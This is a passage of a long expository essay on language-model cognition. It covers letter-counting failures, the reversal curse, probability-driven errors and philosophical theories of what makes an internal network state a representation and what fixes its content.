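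*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on a large set of questions about the letters in words. When asked how often a letter occurs in a word, the models were right 77% of the time on average. Their accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (average correlation −0.05, where 0 means no linear relation). It fell more clearly as the word got longer (−0.21) and as the letter occurred more often (−0.31). The models were worse at locating letters, averaging 44% for a letter's first position and 32% for its last. Tokens mattered more in this task. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven, errors were most closely related to the length of the token containing the letter, though the correlation was only about −0.25. An architectural explanation is therefore more plausible for locating letters than for counting them.

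Some open models do much worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on counting letters, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word.

The leading models had learned to answer the strawberry question by November 2025, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples of small variations that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got wrong. Gemini failed when the question misspelled the word with an extra r and included a confusing parenthesis. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. Such a model could go straight from "strawberry" to "three", as Shea's thinker goes from dogs to barking, without having learned to count. The examples were hand-picked,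 so they show that errors still occurred but not how often, and they predate the models of 2026.

Uzan and Pinter mention two remedies: telling the model to spell out the word first, and letting it run a line of code. Spelling out the word puts each letter into the context as its own token. The tokenizer stays the same, so any error that disappears reflected a limit of one way of doing the task, not of the task itself.

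### The reversal curse

A network trained on a fact can fail to make a simple inference from it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, with thirty paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never could, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. The effect was weaker for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

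The failure almost disappears when the fact is in the context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of sentences about celebrities, and it scored near zero on reversed questions. When they instead put the whole set in the model's context, without fine-tuning, it scored almost perfectly.

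If the architecture is the design alone, the fine-tuned model knows who composed *Abyssal Melodies* but fails to draw an obvious conclusion. If the architecture includes the frozen weights, the model never had that knowledge. Training only built in a tendency to follow one string with another, much as a calculator with a π key can display 3.14159 but cannot identify that number as π. Under the third candidate, general routines seem to reason over whatever is in the context, while the weights supply facts through content-specific steps that run in one direction.

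The division of labour fits later results best. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out its reasoning before answering questions about facts it had learned by fine-tuning. Asked to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed celebrities and what each had done, rejecting those that did not match. Each step recalled a fact in the direction the model had learned it and wrote it into the context, where the model could compare it with the question. This raised the score well above zero, but the score was still far lower than when the facts were supplied in the context, partly because the model often checked its guesses badly.

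Many adults similarly have to run through part of the alphabet forwards to say which letter comes before "q", but this doesn't show that they don't know the alphabet. So a failure of reversal is weak evidence that fine-tuning only rebuilds a model and teaches it nothing. Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that "eagles are a type of bird".

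The evidence is mostly against the idea that the design causes the failure. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained networks of the standard design on facts in which each person or thing was a single item with its own list of numbers, instead of a name made of tokens. These networks learned to reverse new facts, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranks first. Wang and Sun suspect that with ordinary names, a network forms one representation of a person when reading the name and another when predicting it, and fails to connect the two.

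The training task matters as well. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model with a different training objective got about 80% of reversals right, while Llama got none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved reversals by also training on text with the word order reversed. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that attending to text in both directions does not guarantee success for models that fill in gaps anywhere in a passage.

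Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give a likely reason. They hid words in the training sentences and trained networks to fill them in, and the networks then answered many reversed questions correctly. When they never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, the score fell to 0%. Even the successful networks showed little sign of having one representation for both directions. The pattern for a fact was far from the pattern for its reverse, and simple classifiers could not reliably tell a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts, though they could have missed a more complicated relation. The network stores the two related thoughts separately and has both only because its training happened to supply both, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about earlier networks.

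### Probable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted another kind of error from the fact that language models learn by predicting text. They expected models to do better when the right answer was probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. GPT-4 was asked to decode messages by moving every letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. When asked to count a row of 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that occurs far more often in ordinary text.

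The effect is smaller but still present in OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1's accuracy at decoding ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. The model also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. They tested the September 2024 version of o1, so their results don't establish how large the effect is in 2026 models.

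None of the three candidates settles how to classify this. The effect could be cognitive. A person deciphering a smudged letter also relies on expectations about what people write, and is right to do so. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reading given the marks on the page is proportional to how well the reading fits the marks, multiplied by how probable the reading was beforehand:

P(reading | marks) ∝ P(marks | reading) × P(reading)

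If the correct reading fits five times as well as a rival, but the rival is ten times as common, the rival is twice as probable. If a letter is perfectly legible, only the correct reading fits, so expectations make no difference. On this account, GPT-4 decodes unreliably and uses its knowledge of English to settle what the decoding leaves uncertain, so the explanation must include both a limit on processing and a body of knowledge. But the effect could instead come from a fixed bias towards common words that acts at the last step, whatever the model has worked out about the message.

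McCoy and colleagues explain the effect by training history instead. In their approach, which they call teleological, they ask what a system's training rewarded, on what examples and with what computational means. They compare this with explanations in biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the same finding as an explanation at Marr's computational level.

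Training history explains why a network has these weights and not others, which an account of the finished network leaves out. It also helps explain the reversal curse, which depends heavily on which words the network had to predict. But it doesn't compete with cognitive and functional explanations, because they explain different things. Two networks with identical weights would make identical mistakes even if one had acquired its weights by chance. Similarly, an ornithologist who knows why nutcrackers evolved good memories still has to find out how those memories work.

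An experimenter could test whether the output-probability effect is cognitive by changing what the model has reason to expect. For example, they could state in the context that every coded message is a random list of words, then compare the errors with those made without the statement. If the model stopped turning improbable messages into ordinary sentences, its expectations about the messages would be part of the cause. If the errors stayed the same, that would favour a fixed bias, although the model might also have failed to use the statement.

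## When is an internal feature a representation?

Explaining a network's behaviour by what it knows or expects assumes that some state inside it represents that knowledge or expectation. Many machine-learning researchers would readily accept this assumption, because they call any pattern of activation between input and output a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this loose usage serves engineers well but cannot support claims about what a network represents in the sense that matters to cognitive science.

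William Ramsey objects that if every state that helps to cause a network's output is a representation, then to say that the network works by means of representations is to say only that something happens between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes his complaint that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which Ramsey considers vacuous.

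In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey argued that anyone who calls a state a representation must say what it does *as* a representation, beyond passing on a cause's effects. He called this the job description challenge. A bicycle's brake cable connects the lever to the brake, and its tension varies with how hard the rider squeezes. But we don't need to say that the cable represents the squeeze, because the pull already explains the braking. A road map meets the challenge easily. A driver can consult it instead of the streets themselves, and it helps because its lines match the streets.

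### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman wants an account of representation that addresses Ramsey's complaint, as the first step in arguing that language models do more than look up memorised answers. Animals can respond to their surroundings by reflex, or through a feedback loop that continuously adjusts some variable. In other cases they form an internal stand-in for something and process it before acting. Yetman calls only these stand-ins "representations".

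On Yetman's account, a system's internal state R represents z if R carries information about z (information), the system can exploit that information (exploitability), exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z (behaviour), and R plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour (role). Together these conditions are sufficient, but Yetman doesn't say that each is necessary, so a state that fails one might still be a representation.

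Information here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the entropy of R, the average surprise in learning its value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. H(R | z) is the average surprise left for someone who already knows z.

Suppose that half the photographs in a collection show a cat, and that R is a unit that is either on or off. It is on for 90% of the photographs with cats and off for 90% of those without. Overall it is on half the time, so H(R) is 1 bit. For someone who knows whether there is a cat, the two values of R have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

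H(R | z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

So R carries about 0.53 bits of information about cats, while a unit that was always right would carry 1 bit. R is wrong a tenth of the time but loses almost half the information, because nothing marks which signals are wrong.

This is a respectable amount of information, but it doesn't make R a representation. If an engineer sets every weight leading out of the unit to zero, the unit still carries 0.53 bits but no longer affects anything. A unit that was wrong 90% of the time would also carry 0.53 bits, so the measure doesn't determine what would count as R being right. The measure is also symmetrical, so the cats carry as much information about the unit as it does about them, although nobody thinks that the cats represent the unit.

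Large networks also contain many chance correlations. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that different networks develop increasingly similar patterns of activation as they grow because they are all approximating one underlying reality. Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of chance correlations grows with model size. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some of the more local ones remained.

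Yetman's other conditions are meant to exclude cases like these. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who could use it only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit that information, because exploiting it means acting differently depending on what the map shows. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. In an example Yetman borrows from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by whatever route is available. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each route, while one that mentions the squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are covers them all. This is a reasonable answer to Ramsey, since it gives the representation a role that a mere cause does not have.

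Without the role condition, a thing would represent everything it carries information about. A driver's street map, for example, also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock. But nothing the driver does with the map relates to ink, so the map represents streets and not ink.

How we interpret "related to z" matters here. We know that driving relates to streets because we know what drivers are trying to do. If a network labels a photograph "cat", its behaviour relates to cats, but it may relate equally well to fur or pointed ears. The four conditions do not determine which of these an internal feature represents, and philosophers have separate theories of what fixes a state's content.

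### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for representation in language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding takes these criteria from existing theories and offers them as building blocks, not as a complete definition.

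Harding tests for information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. A probe's loss is the average surprisal of the right answer under the probabilities it assigned. The loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty that the activations leave about the property, so subtracting it from the property's entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information. In the cat example, a probe that gives 90% probability to whatever the unit signals has a loss of 0.47 bits, so it reveals all 0.53 bits that the unit carries. A worse probe would reveal less, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

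Harding tests whether a model uses information by removing it from the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Her third criterion, which is more unusual, is that a representation can misrepresent. Suppose BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This can be true only if some state in BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresents this word. To test the suggestion, the researcher would change only that state, so that it indicated a noun. If BERT then rated the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original state had misrepresented the word.

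Misrepresenting a property is different from failing to represent it. An error occurs on a single input, whereas mutual information is defined over activations across many inputs. A single activation, considered alone, is a constant and carries no mutual information about anything. BERT's state can be wrong about "waltzes" only because states of that kind usually indicate parts of speech and because later layers process the word accordingly. If such states were unrelated to parts of speech, this one could not misrepresent the word's part of speech.

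The possibility of error also separates representations from natural signs such as smoke. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, nothing could misrepresent. Mutual information does not require perfect accuracy, so the cat unit carries some even though it is wrong one time in ten. But calling the unit "wrong" assumes that it is supposed to indicate cats, and the formula for mutual information contains no such assumption.

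Harding, like Shea, wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman leaves this criterion out and argues that neither explains the outcome alone. For example, a driver who follows an accurate map with the compass upside down will reliably get lost, while one who uses only the highways will do well even if the map is wrong about all the other roads. Yetman also notes that knowledge is a representational state but cannot be false.

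These examples are evidence against a simple link between accuracy and success, but they are weaker evidence against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. She says that errors usually, but not always, make performance worse. The bad map of Toronto satisfies her criterion because it misrepresents the side streets. People can't know what is false, but a state that counts as knowledge in one situation could have been a false belief in another. The criterion may be unnecessary for some purposes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for beliefs in language models, presumably because anything that counts as a belief can be false.

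Harding also holds that a pattern represents a property relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two places in the city, not only the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Suppose a model uses a city's location to answer questions about distance but not about time zones. Harding can say that it represents the location for the first task but not the second. Yetman requires the pattern to help explain location-related behaviour in general, but doesn't specify how general that behaviour must be. Harding's account is easier to test, since every experiment sets some task. But Yetman's fits Ramsey's demand better, because a state that matters in only one task is harder to tell from a trigger.

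### What "feature" refers to

Both accounts separate the state that represents from what it represents. The word "feature" tends to blur this distinction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use the word for a part of the network, such as a unit or a direction, and sometimes for something outside it, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the first sense a feature is a vehicle, and in the second it is a content. Yetman uses the second sense and calls z the feature.

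The ambiguity can make an experiment seem to show more than it does. Suppose researchers find a direction that is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and name it "the bridge feature". They then find that changing it changes the output, and report that the model uses the bridge feature. Readers may conclude that the model uses information about the bridge. That would require the effects to have something to do with bridges, and the experiment shows only that the direction has effects.

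Researchers who keep the two senses apart also have to work out both which contents a network represents and which vehicles carry them. Williams and colleagues add that contents differ in kind. A direction for Paris would represent an object, whereas the thought that Paris is the capital of France is a whole proposition and can be true or false. Whether and how networks build propositional contents from contents that represent objects is an open question. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a similar question about "John loves Mary".

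### Is the whole network a representation?

Researchers also call an entire trained network a model, which suggests that it represents something, as a scale model represents a bridge. Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, compare this use of "model" with the traditional scientific one. They distinguish two reasons why a network might not help us understand a phenomenon. It may fail to represent the phenomenon, or the empirical link between the two may be missing.

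One network detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Its developers resized and distorted the originals to fit its input size of 299 by 299 pixels. According to Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Tamir and Shech think this loss of similarity can undermine how well the network represents real moles. Sullivan replies that representation does not require similarity. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows how to reverse the inversion can draw the same conclusions about him from it. Similarly, a network can represent moles if there is a way to translate facts about the network into truths about moles. Sullivan accepts that we may not know the right translation for a given network.

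Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, takes a position between these views. A network's inputs and outputs stand for things such as a person's height or weight, so the network as a whole represents its target. Nearly every term in a simple linear equation that predicts weight from height has its own meaning, but Duede finds no good reason to believe this of the units and weights inside a deep network. Duede therefore compares the whole network to a highly idealised scientific model.

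This debate is mostly about what a network represents to the scientists who use it. A network could represent melanoma to a doctor, as a map represents Toronto to a driver, even if none of its internal states stands in for anything in its own processing. In Yetman's terms, the whole network would then be R, and the clinic would be the system that exploits it. So we could settle whether the whole network is a representation and still not know whether its units and directions are. Shech and Tamir do connect the two questions, arguing that studying a network's hidden layers can show how it organises the relevant information.

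### A thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat meets all four of Yetman's conditions if they are taken literally. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms and breaks the heating circuit at a set temperature. The bend carries information about the temperature, and the heating goes on and off accordingly. This keeps the room at about 20 degrees whether the day is mild or freezing, and the strip is part of the mechanism.

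The thermostat's strip also seems to meet Harding's criteria. A candle under the thermostat bends the strip as a warm room would, so the heating stays off even though the room is cold. Straightening the strip would correct the mistake.

Yetman, however, lists feedback loops among the alternatives to representation, and a thermostat is a standard example of one. Yetman could reply that the strip is not a stand-in that the device processes over time, but none of the four conditions mentions such processing. Either the conditions are too easy to meet or some feedback loops contain representations.

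Ramsey's demand gives a better reason to deny that the thermostat's strip represents temperature. The squirrel moves differently on each route, so an explanation that mentions what it represents covers cases that would otherwise need separate explanations. The strip bends the same way every time, and the physics of metals already explains every case. An explanation in terms of representing temperature would also cover digital thermostats, which have no strip, but we could also cover them by noting only that something in each device changes with temperature. This verdict is contested, though little depends on it for a device this simple.

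### An edge detector

Image classifiers often develop units in their early layers that respond to edges. Suppose that such a unit receives the brightness of nine pixels in a square, from 0 for black to 1 for white. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, which is 1 for the left column, 0 for the middle and −1 for the right, then adds the results and a constant of 0. If each pixel in the left column is 0.9 and each in the right is 0.1, the total is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. If the patch is evenly lit, the total is 0.

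The unit carries information about vertical edges. If later layers use this information to recognise door frames, for example, the unit also has a role in producing the output. The behaviour condition is less straightforward, because the network outputs labels such as "door" but never "edge". To apply the condition, we have to count the network's success at recognising doors as behaviour related to edges, which seems fair if that success depends on the edges.

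Whether the unit can be wrong depends on what it is supposed to represent. If it represents only that the pixels get darker from left to right, it can hardly be wrong unless the hardware fails, so it barely satisfies Harding's criterion. It satisfies the criterion easily if it represents that an object ends there, because a shadow on a wall can make it wrong.

Duede doubts that we have good evidence for assigning such contents to units or layers. These networks differ from the visual cortex, which people often cite as a parallel because its early cells detect edges and later ones respond to combinations of them. In the cortex, roughly ten times as much information flows backwards as forwards, and these networks have no comparable backward flow. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced a classification are also hard to interpret. A network that seems to recognise animals may be relying on the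 blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs.

These objections are strongest against claims about later layers, where a researcher may name a unit based on a few pictures that activate it. For a first-layer unit, a researcher can calculate what it responds to from its weights. But this calculation doesn't show whether later layers use the response as a sign of an edge, and testing that requires experiments on those layers.

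### A city in a language model

Suppose that researchers find a direction in a language model that is active when a text is about Paris. It responds to "the French capital" and to the Russian name as well as to "Paris", so it carries information about more than spelling. Suppose also that the model uses it to answer questions about which river runs through the city, what language people speak there and how far it is from Lyon. Then all four of Yetman's conditions hold across a good range of tasks.

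The direction can also misrepresent. A story about Paris, Texas, might activate it and lead the model to place the Eiffel Tower there. If reducing the activation removed the tower from the model's output, that would count as evidence of misrepresentation on Harding's account. The error would be about which place the text concerns. The direction alone can't be wrong about whether Paris is on the Seine, because it represents the city without attributing any property to it.

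Researchers would also have to check that they had found one vehicle rather than two. Wang and Sun suspect a split between reading a name and predicting it. If the same split occurs with cities, the direction active when the model reads "Paris" might play no part when the model is about to write it.

Given all these suppositions, there is a strong case that the direction represents something. Researchers dispute whether it represents the city or only a pattern in the use of words. Williams and colleagues list this among the open questions about language models. A model trained only on text gets all its information about Paris from what people write about it, so any state that carries information about the city also carries information about that writing. Yetman stays neutral. Harding avoids the question by specifying the task in advance and choosing properties, such as parts of speech, that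 can be described in purely linguistic terms. Their tests would give the same results on either reading, as long as the model uses the direction only to produce more text.

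## What fixes the content of a representation in a network?

What counts as a mistake depends on whether a direction for Paris represents the word, a pattern in the words around it, or the city itself. Suppose the direction becomes active when a language model processes a story about a couple who meet under the small replica of the Eiffel Tower in Paris, Texas. The activation is correct if the direction represents the word "Paris", which appears in the text, or a pattern such as "Paris" appearing near words about towers and romance. It is a mistake only if the direction represents the French capital, because the story is set in Texas.

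The imagined direction probably doesn't represent only the word "Paris", since it also responds to "the French capital". We need a theory of content to decide whether it represents the pattern or the city. Some philosophers, including Frances Egan, think content is only a gloss that theorists put on a mechanism, but most look for facts that fix it.

### Causes

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever regularly causes it. In 1987 Jerry Fodor explained why this fails. Suppose that a cat detector also responds to dogs on dark nights. We would like to call this a mistake, but dogs on dark nights regularly cause the response, so the theory implies that the detector represents cats-or-dogs-on-dark-nights and is not mistaken. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. As Landau and Keren point out, the theory also doesn't determine which cause in a chain the detector represents.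 The light that the cat reflects and the image in the eye come between the cat and the detector, and the detector could be said to represent either one.

A defender of a causal theory can limit a state's content to what causes it in good conditions, such as daylight, only by saying which conditions are good without describing them as the ones in which the detector is right. Nor can the defender simply count the most common cause, because a state can represent something that rarely causes it. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, prey animals often take alarm when there is no predator, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. A rabbit may bolt at fifty harmless rustles for every fox, and its alarm is still about predators.

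Both difficulties apply to the Paris direction. If stories about the Texan tower regularly activate it, a causal theorist has to say that it represents "Paris or the Texan town with the tower". The causal chain is also long. Someone visits the city and writes about it, someone else reads this and writes a novel, and software splits the novel into tokens. Tokens are present every time the direction activates, but the city may be several steps back in the chain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so words appear without the things they refer to. If reliability determines content, the direction represents something about words.

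### Functions

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's function fixes its content. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, since animals have hearts today only because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Similarly, frogs evolved to snap at small black things that fly past because most such things were flies, so a frog that catches something else has made a mistake, even if the thing was small, black and flying. If mice have a cat detector because it helped earlier mice avoid cats, then the detector is in error when a dog sets it off on a dark night, which solves the disjunction problem.

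Training, like breeding, is a form of selection. It strengthens states that help to reduce error, so the function of the Paris direction depends on what counted as an error in training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and a model goes on answering "Warsaw". The model is now wrong if its task is to name capitals, but it is still right if its task is to predict what people write, because people still write "Warsaw".

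For a model that has only learned to predict text, Williams favours the second description of the task, because training never checks the model's sentences against the world. Most chatbots are also trained on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the chatbot. The truth of an answer therefore partly explains why the chatbot came to give answers like it. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the same conclusion. They add that a chatbot's states can have the function of tracking facts even if the chatbot, like the rabbit, is not very accurate.

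This is a good argument for feedback in general, but it leaves two gaps when applied to the Paris direction. First, raters reward answers they believe. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney", so one could say that training selects for agreement with raters. A defender can reply that raters are mostly right, and that this explains most of the rewards. Second, the direction probably formed earlier, when the model was learning to predict text. To gain a new function, it would have to survive the later training because it helps produce true answers, not merely because that training left it alone.

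Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. For example, thousands of different sentences show that a scene takes place in Paris, and all of them make "Seine" a likelier continuation than "Thames". A network with a limited number of weights does better if these sentences all produce the same state than if it memorises each one separately, so training favours states that track the situation behind the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find this most plausible in narrow domains such as board games, where fixed rules connect every recorded move to a position on the board. In ordinary text, the network would benefit equally whether we describe the shared state as representing Paris or as representing what those thousands of sentences have in common, so the argument better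 explains why a network would have such a state than what the state represents.

Teleosemantics has an odd consequence for Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person produced by pure chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy has no history, so on a teleosemantic theory its states have no functions and represent nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a finished chatbot. It would give the same answers, but they accept that its states would not be about anything, because nothing would make some of its answers successes and others failures. They think even a little fine-tuning would begin to change this. If they are right, researchers can't find out what a network represents from its weights alone, and also need to know how it got them.

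### Correspondences

A state's function alone doesn't explain how the state performs it. Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines function with a relation to the world that the system can exploit. The relation may be a correlation, as with a cat detector, or a structural correspondence, as with a map.

Rats have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections and tend to be active together. On several models of how rats plan routes, the animal runs through these cells while standing still, and finds a short path because links between cells match links between places. Formally, a structural correspondence is a pairing *f* of internal states with outside things such that, for any two states *a* and *b*,

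R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

Here R is a relation between states, such as being strongly connected, and S is a relation between things, such as being next to each other. R and S can be different kinds of relation, as they are in the rat.

A correspondence by itself proves very little. Paris is about 390 kilometres from Lyon, Lyon is about 280 from Marseille, and Marseille is about 660 from Paris. A model's activations for the three cities might lie at distances in the same order, but any three coffee cups on a desk will match too, provided no two of the gaps between them are equal. The two closest cups can be labelled Lyon and Marseille, with Lyon the one nearer to the third cup, which is labelled Paris. Matching fifty cities is much harder, but a researcher who is free to choose any relation among activations will still find a great many matches.

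Language models' activations correspond to the world in ways that are hard to attribute to luck. In one study that Williams discusses, the activations for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" differed from one another in roughly the way the colours do. In another, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2. But the models might only reflect patterns in language, which in turn reflect the world. Writers presumably mention Paris with Versailles more often than with Marseille, so a network that tracked only which names occur together could end up with a rough map of France.

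Williams sets two conditions for a correspondence to fix content. First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation. Colour differences between neurons might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Second, the system's success must depend on how good the correspondence is. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but even if the brain used the distances between its patterns, the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

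There is some evidence that language models meet the condition of causal sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when certain models name the capital of Poland, some layers add a particular list of numbers to the activations, which shifts the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same list while a model was processing China, the output shifted towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a model given France and Paris as an example might work out the difference between their activations and apply it to Poland. If so, the relation between the two activations would causally affect the model's output.

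Williams proposes altering a model's activations in two ways to test whether its success depends on how they correspond to the world or to word statistics. One change would bring the activations closer to the true relation between countries and capitals, and the other closer to the relation between countries and the cities that writers most often mention with them. The change that improves performance more would show which correspondence the model uses. The experiment needs cases where the two relations differ, such as Australia, which writers may mention with Sydney more often than with Canberra, or Nigeria, which they may mention with Lagos more often than with Abuja. France would be a poor choice because Paris is both its capital and its most famous city.

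Yida Chen and colleagues partly tested this in 2023. When they moved a model's activations for a city away from those a probe associated with the city's true coordinates, the model got worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that they did not compare this with a change towards or away from word statistics. They also scored the answers against the facts. Williams thinks they should have scored the models on how well they predicted text, because that was all the models had learned to do.

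A model whose only task is prediction could still represent the world as a step in making its predictions. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then shift its prediction toward a wrong answer. So the task a model was trained on doesn't settle what its inner states represent. Williams concludes that text-only models may well represent the city, and that existing experiments don't show whether they do.

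### Roles

According to the theories so far, something outside the network fixes content. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, look instead at how a network's states relate to one another. In their example, something is a postage stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. Most stamps are small pieces of gummed paper, but a country could make them of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use scents. The concept gets its meaning from its connections with payment, letters and delivery. These connections are its conceptual role, which can be learned from text because people who have the concept wrote the text.

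On this view, the direction represents Paris if it is connected with the states for France, the Seine and capital cities roughly as our concept of Paris is connected with our concepts of those things. Piantadosi and Hill say that we can't tell what a model's states mean from its training data or objective, and have to examine how the states interact. This is almost the opposite of teleosemantics. The chatbot and its accidental copy have the same internal relations, so if role fixes content, they have the same contents.

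A representation's role does not always fix its content, though. Suppose a unit outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit computes "and". If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". The unit behaves the same way under both readings. In a larger system, it may be possible to tell which reading is right, because the system asserts sentences in one state and withholds those in the other. Piantadosi and Hill accept that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts properly with symbols for true and false. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) further argues that a symbol that obeys the rules for "and" expresses conjunction only if the items on either side of it already express propositions; otherwise, the rule that takes "P and Q" to "P" only shortens strings.

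Names pose a further problem. If a distant planet had an exact duplicate of Paris, the concept of Paris would have the same role there as here, but people on Earth would be thinking about only one of the two cities. Piantadosi and Hill can allow for this because they treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which is essential for the name of a city but may not be for "justice". Their account therefore explains a good deal of what a model grasps about Paris, such as what follows from being there, but something else must determine whether the model's concept refers to Paris or its duplicate.

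### Contact with the world

Many critics think that a model trained on text has nothing beyond that text to fix the content of its representations. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word would lead only to more words, never to the things they are about. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for networks the vector grounding problem, after the lists of numbers, or vectors, that networks use.

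Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the objection in 2020 with a thought experiment about a very intelligent octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It may reply convincingly to a message about coconuts, but it couldn't pick out an actual coconut. Piantadosi and Hill answer that the octopus lacks only part of the concept, much as people who have never heard of H₂O can't pick out water by its chemistry.

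Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the critics that reference is what matters, but deny that it requires direct contact. Few people have been near enriched uranium, but those who have read about it can think about it because a chain of communication connects them to the scientists who handled it. Models learn from the same books, so they belong to the chain too. The chain links a model's representation of Paris causally to the city, and the history of selection in training gives the representation its function. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a similar case about words. We can refer to the mathematician Peano because we belong to a community that uses his name, and a model trained on that community's texts may inherit the reference.

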